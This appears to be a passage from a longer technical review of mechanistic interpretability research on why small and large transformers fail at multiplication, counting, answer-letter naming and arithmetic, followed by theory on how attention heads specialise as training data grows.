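*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres et al., 2025) compares two transformers trained to multiply four-digit numbers. Both have two layers with four attention heads each and were trained on the same 80,800 problems. The standard model saw only the problems and their answers. The other model also saw written working, but the researchers removed eight more tokens of the working after each pass through the data until none was left. This method, called implicit chain of thought, forces the model to do those steps internally.

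The model trained with intermediate steps that were gradually removed got every test problem right. The standard model got less than 1% right, and a larger version with 12 layers and eight heads per layer did no better. But the standard model got about 81% of the digits right, so an eight-digit answer had one or two wrong digits on average. It quickly learned the first digit and the last two, and later the third from last, but never learned the four in between.

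Those middle digits depend on the most partial products. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, so that *a*₀ and *b*₀ are the units. Bai and colleagues define a running sum for each position *k* of the answer:

$$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + \left\lfloor \frac{\hat c_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor, \qquad c_k = \hat c_k \bmod 10$$

The second term of the sum is the carry, and *c* is the digit the model should write. For the hundreds digit of 8331 × 5015, the products are 3 × 5, 3 × 1 and 1 × 0, which add up to 18. The carry from the tens is 1, so the running sum is 19. The model should write 9 and carry 1.

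In the successful model, the first-layer heads collect the pairs of digits. At each position, a head attends to one digit from each factor and writes approximately

$$\alpha A_i + (1-\alpha) B_j$$

where *A* and *B* are the vectors it copies from the two digits and α is the share of its attention on the first. This sum isn't yet a product, but it identifies which two digits to multiply. It stays in the residual stream at that position. When the model later writes an answer digit, second-layer heads attend to the positions that hold the relevant pairs. For the hundreds digit, one of these is the position of *b*₂, where one first-layer head has collected *a*₁ and *b*₁ and another has collected *a*₀ and *b*₂.

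Bai and colleagues inferred these roles mostly from attention patterns. They did not ablate individual heads, but they did change single input digits and measure the effect on each output digit. In the successful model, the middle digits of the answer responded to the earlier input digits they depend on, but some of these links were missing in the standard model. The researchers also trained linear probes, which are simple regressions on a model's activations, to predict the running sum. The probes were much more accurate on the successful model.

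The strongest evidence comes from a change to training. The researchers attached a small regression to the outputs of two second-layer heads and penalised the model when it predicted the running sum badly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h}\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\left(z_k^h - \hat c_k\right)^2$$

The first term is the usual next-token prediction loss, *z* is the regression's prediction from head *h*, and λ weights the penalty. With this auxiliary loss, the same two-layer architecture reached 99% accuracy without writing out intermediate steps. Its attention again formed a storage-and-retrieval pattern, although one second-layer head also attended to all the necessary digits at once.

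The standard model therefore has enough heads and layers for the task, but training settled on a solution without the long-range links. The loss on the middle digits stopped falling although they were the only digits left to learn. This suggests that the model lacks a mechanism. It does not show that the model's heads have no clear function, because Bai and colleagues did not work out what those heads do. They found that the successful model arranges the ten digits in its final layer as the corners of a pentagonal prism, while the standard model shows no obvious pattern. But they made this comparison at the hundreds digit, which the standard model learns to predict, so it evidently has some way of computing that digit even if its activations look disordered.

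### Multiplication with too few heads

In an earlier study, *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) varied the number of heads directly. They trained one-layer models to multiply a five-digit number by a single digit. Some models wrote the answer in the usual order and others in reverse, units first.

| Heads | Accuracy, usual order | Accuracy, units first |
|---|---|---|
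| 1 | 66.2% | 83.6% |
| 2 | 85.3% | 96.3% |
| 3 | 89.8% | 99.3% |
| 5 | 91.1% | 100% |

The three-head model that writes in the usual order gets about a tenth of its answers wrong, but each of its heads does a different part of the calculation. One supplies the digit for the basic product, another supplies the carry from the next column, and the third handles cases in which a carry causes a further carry. When Qiu and colleagues disabled the head for the basic product, the loss on basic products rose sharply. Disabling either of the other heads had little effect on that loss. Many of the model's errors occur in long chains of carries, as in 47134 × 9. The researchers attribute these errors to the fact that the heads together cover only three neighbouring digits.

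With fewer than three heads, each head took on several of these jobs, and with more than three, some heads did the same job. This supports the idea that weak models have less specialised heads, since the models whose heads shared jobs were also less accurate. However, Qiu and colleagues report the sharing without measuring it, and a model with fewer heads also reads fewer digits at once. Shared jobs also don't rule out high accuracy. In the table, a two-head model that writes the units first reaches 96.3%, which is higher than a three-head model using the usual order.

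When both factors had five digits, the one-layer models got none of the answers right. When answers were written in the usual digit order, the units digit was always correct and the leading digit was correct 91% of the time, but the six middle digits were correct only 10% to 13% of the time, which is about chance level. Using a deeper model raised accuracy to 1.6%. Combining the deeper model with reversed answers and a larger share of easy training problems raised accuracy to 99.9%. As with the four-digit models, the architecture could support a solution, but training did not produce it without these changes.

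### Finding an answer and naming its letter

In multiplication, the failing model never forms the intermediate results it needs. On a multiple-choice question, a model can fail at a later step, because it has to find the answer and then name the letter beside it. Wiegreffe and colleagues designed their colour questions to separate these two steps. The prompt states the right colour, as in the earlier example about yellow corn, and every model they tested produced "yellow" 100% of the time when asked for the colour itself. If one of these models fails the lettered version, the problem must be in matching the colour to its letter.

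The colour questions were compared with two harder sets: HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, and MMLU, a set of exam questions. Many models were nearly perfect on the colours but much worse on the other two. Because these models could reliably name the letter of an answer, their errors on the harder sets came mainly from not finding the answer.

The detailed analysis concentrates on Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. Wiegreffe and colleagues took two versions of a question with the right answer in different positions, and copied one layer's output at the last token from one version into the other. Copying layer 24's output switched the predicted letter on both the colours task and HellaSwag. Copying the output of earlier layers had little effect, although layers 22 and 23 contributed slightly on HellaSwag. A single head produced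 most of layer 24's effect on HellaSwag.

The later layers strengthen the choice. To follow this, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream after each layer to give the logits the model would produce if it stopped there. Attention in layers 26, 27 and 29 widened the lead of the chosen letter, while the MLPs raised the logits of all four letters by similar amounts. Only one to four heads in each of these layers had a noticeable effect on any letter, and some heads favoured particular letters. The layers with the largest effects were much the same on all three sets of questions, so Olmo appears to use the same specialised heads on questions that are easy for it and on questions it often gets wrong.

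This analysis, though, covers only the best model of each family and only prompts that the model answered correctly. On a question that the model gets wrong, these heads might still work correctly but output the letter of a wrong answer, or they might not work properly.

Results with unusual option letters hint at how the naming step can fail. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's middle layers first favoured A, B, C or D, which weren't in the prompt. The model switched to the right letters only at layer 29. The researchers suggest that this late switch could explain why some models do poorly on unfamiliar formats.

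They also looked at poor performance directly, using the base version of Olmo 7B. Its sudden early improvement on the colour questions, described above, came while it still did badly on the harder sets. Even when the finished model answers questions in those sets correctly, the right letter leads by only a small and variable margin, as seen in layers 30 and 31. This margin shows how confident the model is in its correct answers, but not which heads are responsible for its wrong ones.

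### Counts that never reach the answer

A model can also contain the right answer and fail to output it. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) studied questions such as "How many cats are in the passage?" in models from the Pythia, Qwen and Mistral families. When Qwen3-8B had to choose among the digits 1 to 9, it was right 13.7% of the time, barely above the 11% expected from guessing. Yet a linear probe recovered the count from its middle layers with an R² above 0.99, meaning that the probe's predictions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the true counts. If counts are spread evenly from 1 to 9, an R² of 0.99 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25, so rounding usually gives the right number.

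Garcia's main probe has a somewhat easier task than the model does. It averages the activations at the cats' positions, so the researcher has already found the items to be counted. It also reaches an R² of 0.977 at layer 0, where the model has done very little processing. A second probe, trained on layer 2, reads only the last token of the prompt, where the model must produce its answer. It has an R² of 0.993 and gives the right count 96% of the time after rounding. This is better evidence that the count is available at that position.

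Garcia's explanation is geometric. The model computes the logit of a digit *k* by taking the dot product of the final residual stream with a vector *w* for that digit. Suppose the stream contains the count *n* as a multiple of some direction *u*:

$$w_k \cdot (h_0 + n u) = w_k \cdot h_0 + n\,(w_k \cdot u)$$

Here *h*₀ is everything else in the stream. If *w* and *u* are perpendicular, the last term is zero, and changing the count has no direct effect on the digit's logit. A probe can still find *u* because Garcia trains it to do so. In Qwen3-8B, the cosine between the count directions and the digit vectors was at most 0.032 in absolute value, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. Two random directions would give about 0.013.

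To test this explanation, Garcia retrained only the nine digit vectors. Accuracy rose from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model had to answer with a digit, but stayed at 0% when it could write freely, because it began its answers with other words. Training small additions to the attention layers had a larger effect. The model then answered 83% of prompts correctly when writing freely on a mix of counting and addition tasks. The probe's direction in layer 2 hardly changed, but the correct digit's median rank among about 152,000 tokens in the final layer improved from roughly 56,000 to 1.

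These repairs are consistent with a blocked output step, but they don't prove it. Retraining may teach the model a new way to count instead of letting it output a count it already had. In a smaller comparison with one random seed, retraining the MLPs gave 96% accuracy, more than any of the attention changes Garcia tried, but left the correct digit much harder to read with the logit lens than those changes did. The near-perpendicular directions may also matter less than they seem to. On more natural passages with a chat prompt, Qwen3-8B gave the right count 88.7% of the time when it could write up to 15 tokens, even though the cosine was just 0.015. The extra tokens may have given the model another way to produce the count.

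Qwen3-8B's counting accuracy also depends heavily on the prompt. With other prompt formats and length limits, its accuracy on counting in free text ranged from 0.1% to 38.8%. A researcher who used only one of these formats could easily misjudge how well the model's components work.

### Different models, different counting errors

Different models make different counting errors, which would be unexpected if a shared geometric problem caused them all. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. The table shows results for five of the models on lists of common English words. The third column gives the accuracy of a last-layer probe on lists that the model got wrong.

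| Model | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy when the model is wrong | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 89% | 86% | too high |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 85% | a nearby even number |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 96% | too low |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39% | 90% | often a nearby even number |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 95% | mostly a few numbers such as 8, 9 and 11 |

Qwen 2.5 32B always counted common-word lists of ten items correctly, but it was right only 5% of the time on lists of eleven, which it usually counted as twelve. Models in the same family do not always share these patterns, since the 27-billion-parameter Gemma favoured even numbers and the 9-billion-parameter one did not. All seven models counted lists of random strings more accurately than lists of common words, even though the random strings used about four times as many tokens per item, so splitting items into more tokens was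 not the problem.

OLMo 2 32B got fewer than a third of the lists right, but a probe could read the true count from its last layer at least as well as from the last layers of models that did much better. Probe scores therefore did not indicate which models could count. The comparison is imperfect because each score covers only the lists that model got wrong, and these differ between models. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the less accurate models never formed a count.

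Ait Hou and colleagues trained a probe on lists of 3 to 10 items, and it predicted about 10 for every longer list. It had learned to distinguish the sizes it had seen, but had not learned a signal that keeps growing with the count.

The researchers then looked for a repair that would work across models. Multiplying the output of a late MLP by −0.5 corrected 20% to 25% of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models. It corrected only 5.5% in Gemma 27B, which makes the same kind of error, so the same error can come from different components in different models. Even in Qwen 32B, a version applied to all lists corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. The late MLP in Qwen seems to push the answer towards certain numbers, so reversing its output fixes errors caused by that push but also spoils answers that the push had made correct.

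Asking the models to write out the items first nearly eliminated the errors, with Qwen 32B, Gemma 27B and OLMo 32B getting between 97% and 100% of lists right. Counting is easier this way, but the result shows that these models can count under suitable conditions.

### Why readable information may go unused

A probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but researchers need an intervention to test whether the model uses it. They can test this most clearly in a small model whose task has a known solution.

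Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models with one head per layer to close brackets of 20 types in the right order. After "( [ {", for example, the brackets must close as "} ] )". To choose a closing bracket, the model must identify the most recently opened bracket that is still open, but it does not need to track how many are open (the depth).

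Probes could recover the depth from the residual stream fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67 on harder versions of the task. But when Sharma and colleagues removed the directions the probes used, the models lost no accuracy. Preventing the second-layer head from attending to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection. All these models were almost perfect, so even accurate models can contain information they don't use.

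However, further interventions suggested that the depth directions do help compute where the head attends. Removing information at one point in a model can therefore leave accuracy unchanged even though an earlier component used it. For the counting models, neither an accurate probe nor a single intervention that leaves accuracy unchanged is enough to show whether the count contributes to the answer.

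### Arithmetic by many partial rules

So far, the failing models have either lacked a mechanism or failed to output its result. On short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =", a model can have many specialised parts that all contribute to the answer and still get it wrong. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traced such problems through four language models, mainly Llama 3 8B. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. MLPs in the middle and late layers then raise the logit of the answer.

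Within those MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on an operation. Many of these neurons follow a recognisable rule. One is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when one of the operands is even or falls in a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues call these rules heuristics. They matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one heuristic.

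No single rule gives the answer. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 raises the score of 158, but also the scores of 30 other numbers. If another neuron raised the scores of numbers that end in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would get both boosts. With enough overlapping rules, the right number gets the highest total score.

Ablation supports this account. When the researchers removed all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on problems where that rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy fell less on problems where the rule didn't apply. The drop was partial because several other rules still favoured the right answer. Removing neurons that matched several of a problem's rules reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of neurons for unrelated rules.

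Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones matched more rule neurons on average, so too few matching rules did not explain the errors. Instead, the neurons' total effect was too weak, raising the right answer's logit slightly less than on the problems the model solved. Some neurons failed to respond to problems that fitted their rule, and others responded but raised the right answer's logit only a little.

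The failures therefore resemble the faint-signal model from the 55% example, in which many neurons each add a small amount. The neurons have describable functions, but the model makes mistakes because their combined contribution is too small. The evidence for this is limited because the difference between problems the model got right and those it got wrong was small. The researchers also measured only how strongly the neurons pushed towards the right answer, although an error also depends on how strongly they favour a wrong one.

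They also followed the rules through the training of Pythia 6.9B, starting at step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint at which the model was good at arithmetic. Neurons gradually took on their final rules. At each checkpoint, the neurons that would keep their rules to the end made an average of 79% of the total contribution from rule neurons. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint tested. The rules were the main mechanism from the first of these checkpoints, but they did not test what the model did when it was still bad at arithmetic.

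### Models that differ only in their random seed

In most of these comparisons, the models differ in more than whether they solve the task. The two multiplication models were trained differently, and the counting models came from different companies. A cleaner test would use models that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and usually the order of the training data.

Some seeds produce failures. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight runs of one language model on ordinary web text and measures their quality by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Five runs succeeded, with perplexities between 19.0 and 19.7, and three failed, with perplexities of 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The paper separates the runs by perplexity before it considers how interpretable they are, because broken models can be deceptively easy to interpret. If so, a model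 can have parts with recognisable functions and still fail as a whole.

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), five of nine seeds produced a usable model, and the other four failed in different ways. The paper measures the number of independent directions in which the residual stream varies. In one failed run this number fell below five in the early layers, in another it rose above 130 in the middle layers, and in a third it stayed near three throughout. All four failed runs, but none of the successful ones, had components that wrote vectors pointing away from the directions used for the output. These measurements describe whole layers, so they don't show whether the heads of the failed models had distinct roles. Both papers also study general text prediction, where a run can fail in many ways at once.

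The sorting models of Gatmiry and colleagues are closer to a matched pair on a simple task, because they differed only in their starting weights and only some of them could sort very long lists. The successful models divided the work between layers in a way that the failing ones did not. The failing models still had an effective mechanism for lists of the usual length.

Training with a different random seed can also change a model's mechanism without changing its accuracy. Sharma and colleagues trained four models with different seeds to match verbs to their subjects, and all were more than 99% accurate. Blocking the second-layer head's attention from the verb to the subject reduced three of them to chance accuracy, but the fourth could evidently use another route. Comparing one successful model with one failed model might therefore reveal differences unrelated to the failure, so researchers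 would need to compare several of each.

### Four kinds of failure

The failures in these studies fall into four broad types, although a single model can show more than one.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing mechanism | The model lacks a step that the task requires | The middle digits in the standard model of Bai and colleagues | Probes can't recover the intermediate result, and supplying it corrects the answer |
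| Partial coverage | A mechanism works on some inputs but not others | Long chains of carries in the three-head model of Qiu and colleagues | Errors cluster on one kind of input, and ablation damages only the other kinds |
| Failed output step | The right result is present but does not determine the answer | Counts in the models of Ait Hou and colleagues | Probes recover the result on wrong answers, and changing later components brings it out |
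| Competing influence | A working mechanism is outweighed by other components | The two heads whose removal improved the docstring model | Ablating the competing components raises accuracy |

The first type is the easiest to mistake for vague components. A model that lacks a necessary step may still have other, quite specialised heads, as in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model that could copy a repeated label but not retrieve a new one. Ablating those heads might not change accuracy, because the missing step already prevents the right answer.

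A failed output step can be hard to distinguish from a competing influence. In Qwen 32B, the true count is readable, but a late MLP appears to push the answer towards an even number. This could be described as a failure to output the count or as competition from the MLP. Competition may also contribute to GPT-2 small's errors on IOI. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found a feature in layer 8 whose activity best separates wrong answers from right ones, but this is only a correlation.

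The arithmetic errors in Llama 3 8B are not a clear case of partial coverage, because the problems it got wrong matched many rules. The combined effect of those rules was too weak. Such errors could arise without any missing part or strong competing mechanism.

A further possibility is that small inaccuracies build up over a long input. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, assume that each attention step is slightly off, and that the model gives a wrong answer once the accumulated error crosses a threshold. From this and some assumptions about how the errors are distributed, they derive the accuracy *a* on a task of length *c*:

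$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\,\gamma\left(\frac{q}{2},\, \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)$$

Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete version. The parameter *r* measures the noise in each step, and *q* is roughly the number of wrong directions in which the output can drift. With *q* = 2, the formula simplifies to

$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

If *r* is 0.001, accuracy is almost 100% for a list of 10 items, 67% for 30 and 24% for 60. Components with the same functions and the same small imprecision give nearly perfect accuracy on short lists and very low accuracy on long ones.

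Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on about 200,000 prompts for tasks such as reversing lists and adding numbers. It fitted the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 well in most cases, but failed completely in one. These models are far larger than the others in this section. The researchers examined only the models' answers and did not measure noise in any attention head, so the fit shows only that accumulating noise could produce the observed decline.

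## Theory and experiments on how much data heads need to specialise

When a model fails, its heads may lack clear roles because training went wrong or the training data contained too little evidence for those roles. It is hard to separate these explanations by following one model through training, since more training usually also means more data. Catteau and colleagues instead trained models on datasets of fixed sizes. They also analysed a simplified attention layer mathematically and found that its heads can become different without learning anything useful from the difference.

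### Syntactic heads and the size of the dataset

Catteau and colleagues trained small versions of BERT, which learns by predicting hidden words in a text. Each model had four layers with eight heads per layer. The training sets ranged from 1,000 to 60,000 sequences of 128 tokens (0.13 to 7.7 million tokens) from books and English Wikipedia, with five models trained on each set. Models with little data soon began to memorise it, so they evaluated every model at the checkpoint with the lowest error on held-out text.

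They scored the heads on 1,000 newspaper sentences in which linguists had marked the word that each word depends on. In "The old dog chased a cat", "old" depends on "dog", and "dog" depends on "chased". A head recovers the first of these links if its strongest attention weight for "old" is on "dog". The attachment score is the share of links that the best single head recovers.

The attachment score rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes, which lay between 1,000 and 60,000 sequences, and then levelled off. The models' error changed abruptly over the same range. Scores varied more between random seeds near this transition. The pattern held at four learning rates, although the dataset size at which the heads emerge may depend on the learning rate.

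This connects syntactic heads to the amount of data, but the score measures only where a head attends. A head that always attended to the next word would recover some links, such as the one from "old" to "dog". The overall score also comes from one head, so it can't show that several heads have different functions.

Interventions during training show that syntactic attention can affect how well a model performs. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained larger BERT models with an extra loss term that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words. After 100,000 steps, a normal model chose the grammatical sentence in a pair 74% of the time. The penalty lowered this to 67%, while the reward left it at 74% but made the model worse at predicting words, raising the loss from 1.77 to 2.39. Among normal models that differed only in their seed,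 the attachment score did not correlate with ability.

### Finding one informative token among noise

The mathematical part of the work concerns a much simpler task. Each input is a sequence of tokens, each a vector of *D* numbers. Every token contains random noise, and one, at a random position, also contains a signal. The model must return that token. The signal is a weighted mixture of a few hidden features, which are directions in the space of token vectors. The features are the same in every sequence, but their weights can change.

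The model is a single attention layer. Each head has one trainable vector and scores every token by its dot product with that vector. It then returns the average of the tokens, weighted by the softmax of their scores. The model's output is the plain average over all heads. Two quantities describe how much the heads could learn and how much they did learn:

$$\alpha = \frac{N}{D}, \qquad m_{hf} = \frac{k_h \cdot k^*_f}{D}$$

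The data ratio α is *N*/*D*, where *N* is the number of training sequences and *D* is also the number of weights in each head. The overlap *m* compares the vector of head *h* with the vector of hidden feature *f*. An overlap of zero means that the head has learned nothing about that feature.

A small example shows why two heads might need to differ. Suppose there are ten tokens, two features and two heads. The informative token always contains the first feature with weight 1. It contains the second with weight 3 in half of the sequences and −3 in the other half. Ignore the noise, so that the other nine tokens score zero. A head with overlaps (1, 1) gives the informative token a score of 1 + 3 = 4 in the positive sequences and 1 − 3 = −2 in the negative ones. Its attention weight on that token is then

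$$\frac{e^4}{e^4+9} = 0.86 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{e^{-2}}{e^{-2}+9} = 0.01$$

The table gives the weight on the informative token, averaged over both heads. The error is the sum of squared differences from the ideal weights, which are 1 for the informative token and 0 for the rest.

| Overlaps of the two heads | Weight, positive sequences | Weight, negative sequences | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
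| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

Two identical heads that use the flipping feature fail on half of the sequences. If the heads are opposite, one of them finds the informative token in each sequence while the other attends almost entirely to noise, so their average attention weight on that token stays below one half.

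### Why specialisation has a threshold

Separating two identical heads along the flipping feature slightly reduces the error on each sequence, so the total reduction grows with the number of sequences. It also makes the weights larger, which increases the regularisation penalty by an amount that does not depend on the number of sequences. For small separations, both the reduction in error and the increase in penalty grow with the square of the separation, so whichever is larger for a tiny separation is also larger for a slightly bigger one. With too little data, the increase in penalty is larger and the best separation is exactly zero. The heads begin to split only when there are enough sequences for the total reduction in error to exceed the increase in penalty.

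Catteau and colleagues derive a simple version of this for strong regularisation and a first feature whose average weight is zero. Near zero overlap, the quantity that training minimises is approximately

$$\text{constant} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\lambda - \alpha C\right) m^2$$

where λ is the strength of the regularisation and *C* measures how quickly the error falls as a head aligns with the feature. The threshold is at α = λ/*C*. If λ is 3 and *C* is 0.5, the threshold is 6, so a model with *D* = 5,000 needs 30,000 sequences. At 29,000, the best overlap is still zero.

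Just above the threshold, the overlap grows continuously from zero, and the error curve bends without jumping. The bend is sharp only when *N* and *D* are infinitely large, but simulations with *D* = 2,000 matched the predictions closely.

On other tasks, a head can specialise abruptly once it has enough training data, depending partly on the attention function. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) analyses one head that learns to copy the previous token. With softmax attention, the head attended uniformly to all positions when trained on fewer than about 300 sequences, and its error dropped abruptly at that threshold. In the paper's theory, uniform attention and copying are separate solutions, and copying becomes the better one at the threshold. With linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the copying pattern formed gradually.

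### Heads that differ only by fitting noise

With enough regularisation, the two-head model goes straight from identical heads to specialised ones. With weak regularisation, Catteau and colleagues found a phase in between, where the heads differ but neither has learned the flipping feature.

| Phase | Overlap with the constant feature | Overlap with the flipping feature | Distance between heads |
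|---|---|---|---|
| Identical heads | equal and positive | zero | zero |
| Heads that fit noise | equal and positive | zero | positive |
| Specialised heads | equal and positive | opposite signs | positive |

The heads in the middle phase have moved apart in directions that contain no signal. They can do so because a small sample of noise always has accidental structure. If the noise has a variance of 1 in every direction, the largest variance along any direction in a sample of *N* tokens is about

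$$\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha}}\right)^2$$

With as many sequences as dimensions, the largest variance along any direction is 4. Along that direction, many informative tokens lie far out on one side or the other, much as they would if it were a flipping feature. Two heads pointing in opposite directions along it can then pick out these tokens better. With 100 times as many sequences, the largest variance is only 1.2, so the heads have much less to exploit.

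Extending the earlier example shows how this affects an ablation experiment. Suppose the heads have learned the constant feature but not the flipping one, and that the informative tokens in the training set happen to have a value of 2 or −2 along a third, meaningless direction. One head has an overlap of 1 with this direction and the other an overlap of −1. The direction does not help on new sequences, so the example sets its value there to zero. The table compares the errors of these heads with those of the specialised pair, before and after one head is removed.

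| | Training sequences, both heads | Training sequences, one head | New sequences, both heads | New sequences, one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that fit noise | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Specialised heads | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Both noise-fitting heads do the same useful work, so removing one makes no difference on new sequences. With random noise along the third direction, as in the full model, these heads would do slightly worse than identical ones. On the training sequences, however, the two pairs look alike. In each pair, the heads attend to the informative token in different sequences, and removing either head raises the error, so a researcher could reasonably conclude that each head in both pairs has its own job.

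Distinct attention patterns are therefore weak evidence of specialisation, and even a drop in performance after ablation can mislead if researchers measure it on data the model has memorised. Growing differences between heads during a language model's training are also weak evidence, unless there is separate evidence of what each head does.

Noise-fitting also delays real specialisation. Weaker regularisation normally lowers the amount of data that heads need to split along a true feature, but once it is weak enough for the noise-fitting solution to fit the training data best, that amount rises again. Similar solutions, which researchers call memorisation, exist in older models of neural networks without attention.

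Simulations with *D* = 6,000 agreed with the theory in this phase, but nobody has shown that the phase occurs in a language model. The BERT experiment recorded the error and the attachment score, neither of which would reveal heads that differ only in noise. A model trained repeatedly on a small dataset with weak regularisation would be a natural place to look for such heads.

### A cascade from strong to weak features

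When a task has several features of different strengths, the heads recover them one after another as the dataset grows. Catteau and colleagues studied this with features whose weights vary around zero, so no constant feature helps the model at the start. With very little data, the heads recover no feature, and the error on new sequences initially rises as the model fits noise. The heads recover the strongest feature once the dataset passes a threshold size, and the weaker features at larger sizes.

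The researchers also worked out when a feature is recoverable at all, by any method that knows how the data were generated. If ν is the variance of the feature's weight across sequences, recovery is possible only when αν² is greater than 1. The best achievable overlap is then

$$q = \frac{\alpha\nu^2 - 1}{\nu(\alpha\nu + 1)}$$

where 1 means perfect recovery. For tokens with 1,000 dimensions and features with strengths of 4, 1 and 0.5, this gives:

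| Training sequences | ν = 4 | ν = 1 | ν = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 8,000 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.40 |

Attention heads need more data than this ideal method, but they recover the features in the same order.

The BERT models did not show such a cascade. Catteau and colleagues scored the four most common grammatical relations separately (noun subjects, determiners, compounds and the markers that include prepositions), and all four emerged at the same dataset size. This is consistent with the theory if the relations are about equally strong, since equally strong features share a threshold. But there is no independent measure of a relation's strength, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the cascade.

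### The same stages during training

Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, followed the same kind of model through training, with new sequences at every step. All heads first move together towards the average signal and separate only later. In the two-feature case, they all start by learning the constant feature and ignoring the flipping one. In a simulation with *D* = 10,000, the heads began to learn the constant feature after about 1 unit of training time and to split along the flipping feature after about 10.

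The delay occurs because the heads start out almost equally unrelated to the flipping feature. Their initial overlaps are tiny random numbers of about η/√*D*, where η sets the size of the starting weights. These overlaps grow exponentially, so the time until they become noticeable is roughly

$$\tau \approx \frac{1}{C}\log\frac{\sqrt{D}}{\eta}$$

With *C* = 0.5 and η = 1, this is 9.2 for *D* = 10,000 and 13.8 for *D* = 1,000,000. Catteau and colleagues show that the same *C* sets the dataset threshold, at least for strong regularisation and very small starting weights. A feature that needs more data therefore also takes longer to learn, and some of the sudden changes during training may reflect how much data the model has seen so far.

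After the first split, the heads learn further features in order of strength. With three features and eight heads, standard softmax heads learn the eight possible combinations of signs (such as plus, minus, plus), so each head overlaps with all three features instead of specialising in one. Someone looking for one feature per head could miss this pattern and conclude that the heads' roles are vague.

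Many heads also remain redundant, and in this model they harm performance. Softmax weights always sum to one, so a head that has nothing relevant to attend to still outputs noise. In the two-head example, the opposite head does this on every sequence. Sagitova and colleagues tested two alternative attention functions that let a head switch off, and both gave lower errors. One of them, Bayes-softmax, also tended to produce heads with one feature each. On a handwritten-digit image task, standard softmax heads mixed several digits together, while Bayes-softmax heads separated them clearly.

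Lower error doesn't always come with more cleanly specialised heads, though. The other alternative, softmax-1, performed better than standard softmax even though its heads still learned mixtures. Redundant heads aren't always harmful either. In earlier theoretical work on linear regression, they made almost no difference when the model was large.

### What to expect from a model of middling accuracy

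The theory predicts that a half-accurate model has recovered some features well and others not at all. In the table of recoverable features, training on 2,000 sequences gives an overlap of 0.86 with the strongest feature, while the weakest is not recovered at all. The intermediate feature is a partial exception. Its overlap is 0.33, because a feature that has only just crossed its threshold is recovered only weakly.

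Such a model's accuracy should also vary from one sequence to the next, because the weights of the features do. The model should do well when a feature it has recovered is strong, and badly when most of the signal lies in a feature it has missed. This resembles the patchy model from the 55% example more than the faint-signal one.

A small transformer behaved similarly on a different task in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026), where the next token depends on three groups of earlier positions, each less important than the one before. All three heads first attended to the most important group, then one moved to the second, and eventually each head attended to a different group. With only 600 training samples, the model attended to the first two groups and gave very little weight to the third, even after it had begun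 to overfit. Catteau and colleagues repeated the task with datasets of different sizes, training each model until it stopped improving, and found that models trained on larger datasets attended to more of the groups.

The theory partly supports the idea that weak models have unspecialised heads, but mainly for the weakest models. Below the first data threshold, no head has a distinct role. Above it, more data adds roles one at a time, and a model can have some specialised heads and still make many errors. Accuracy alone would not show whether any heads have specialised, because heads that fit noise can also produce middling performance.

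### What the solvable model leaves out

Its single layer rules out circuits like the one for indirect objects, in which heads depend on the output of earlier heads. Each head has one trainable direction, so its attention depends on the tokens it scores but not on a query from the current token. All heads also copy tokens unchanged and contribute equally to the output. In a language model, heads can write different information to the residual stream, and later layers can ignore a head that returns noise.

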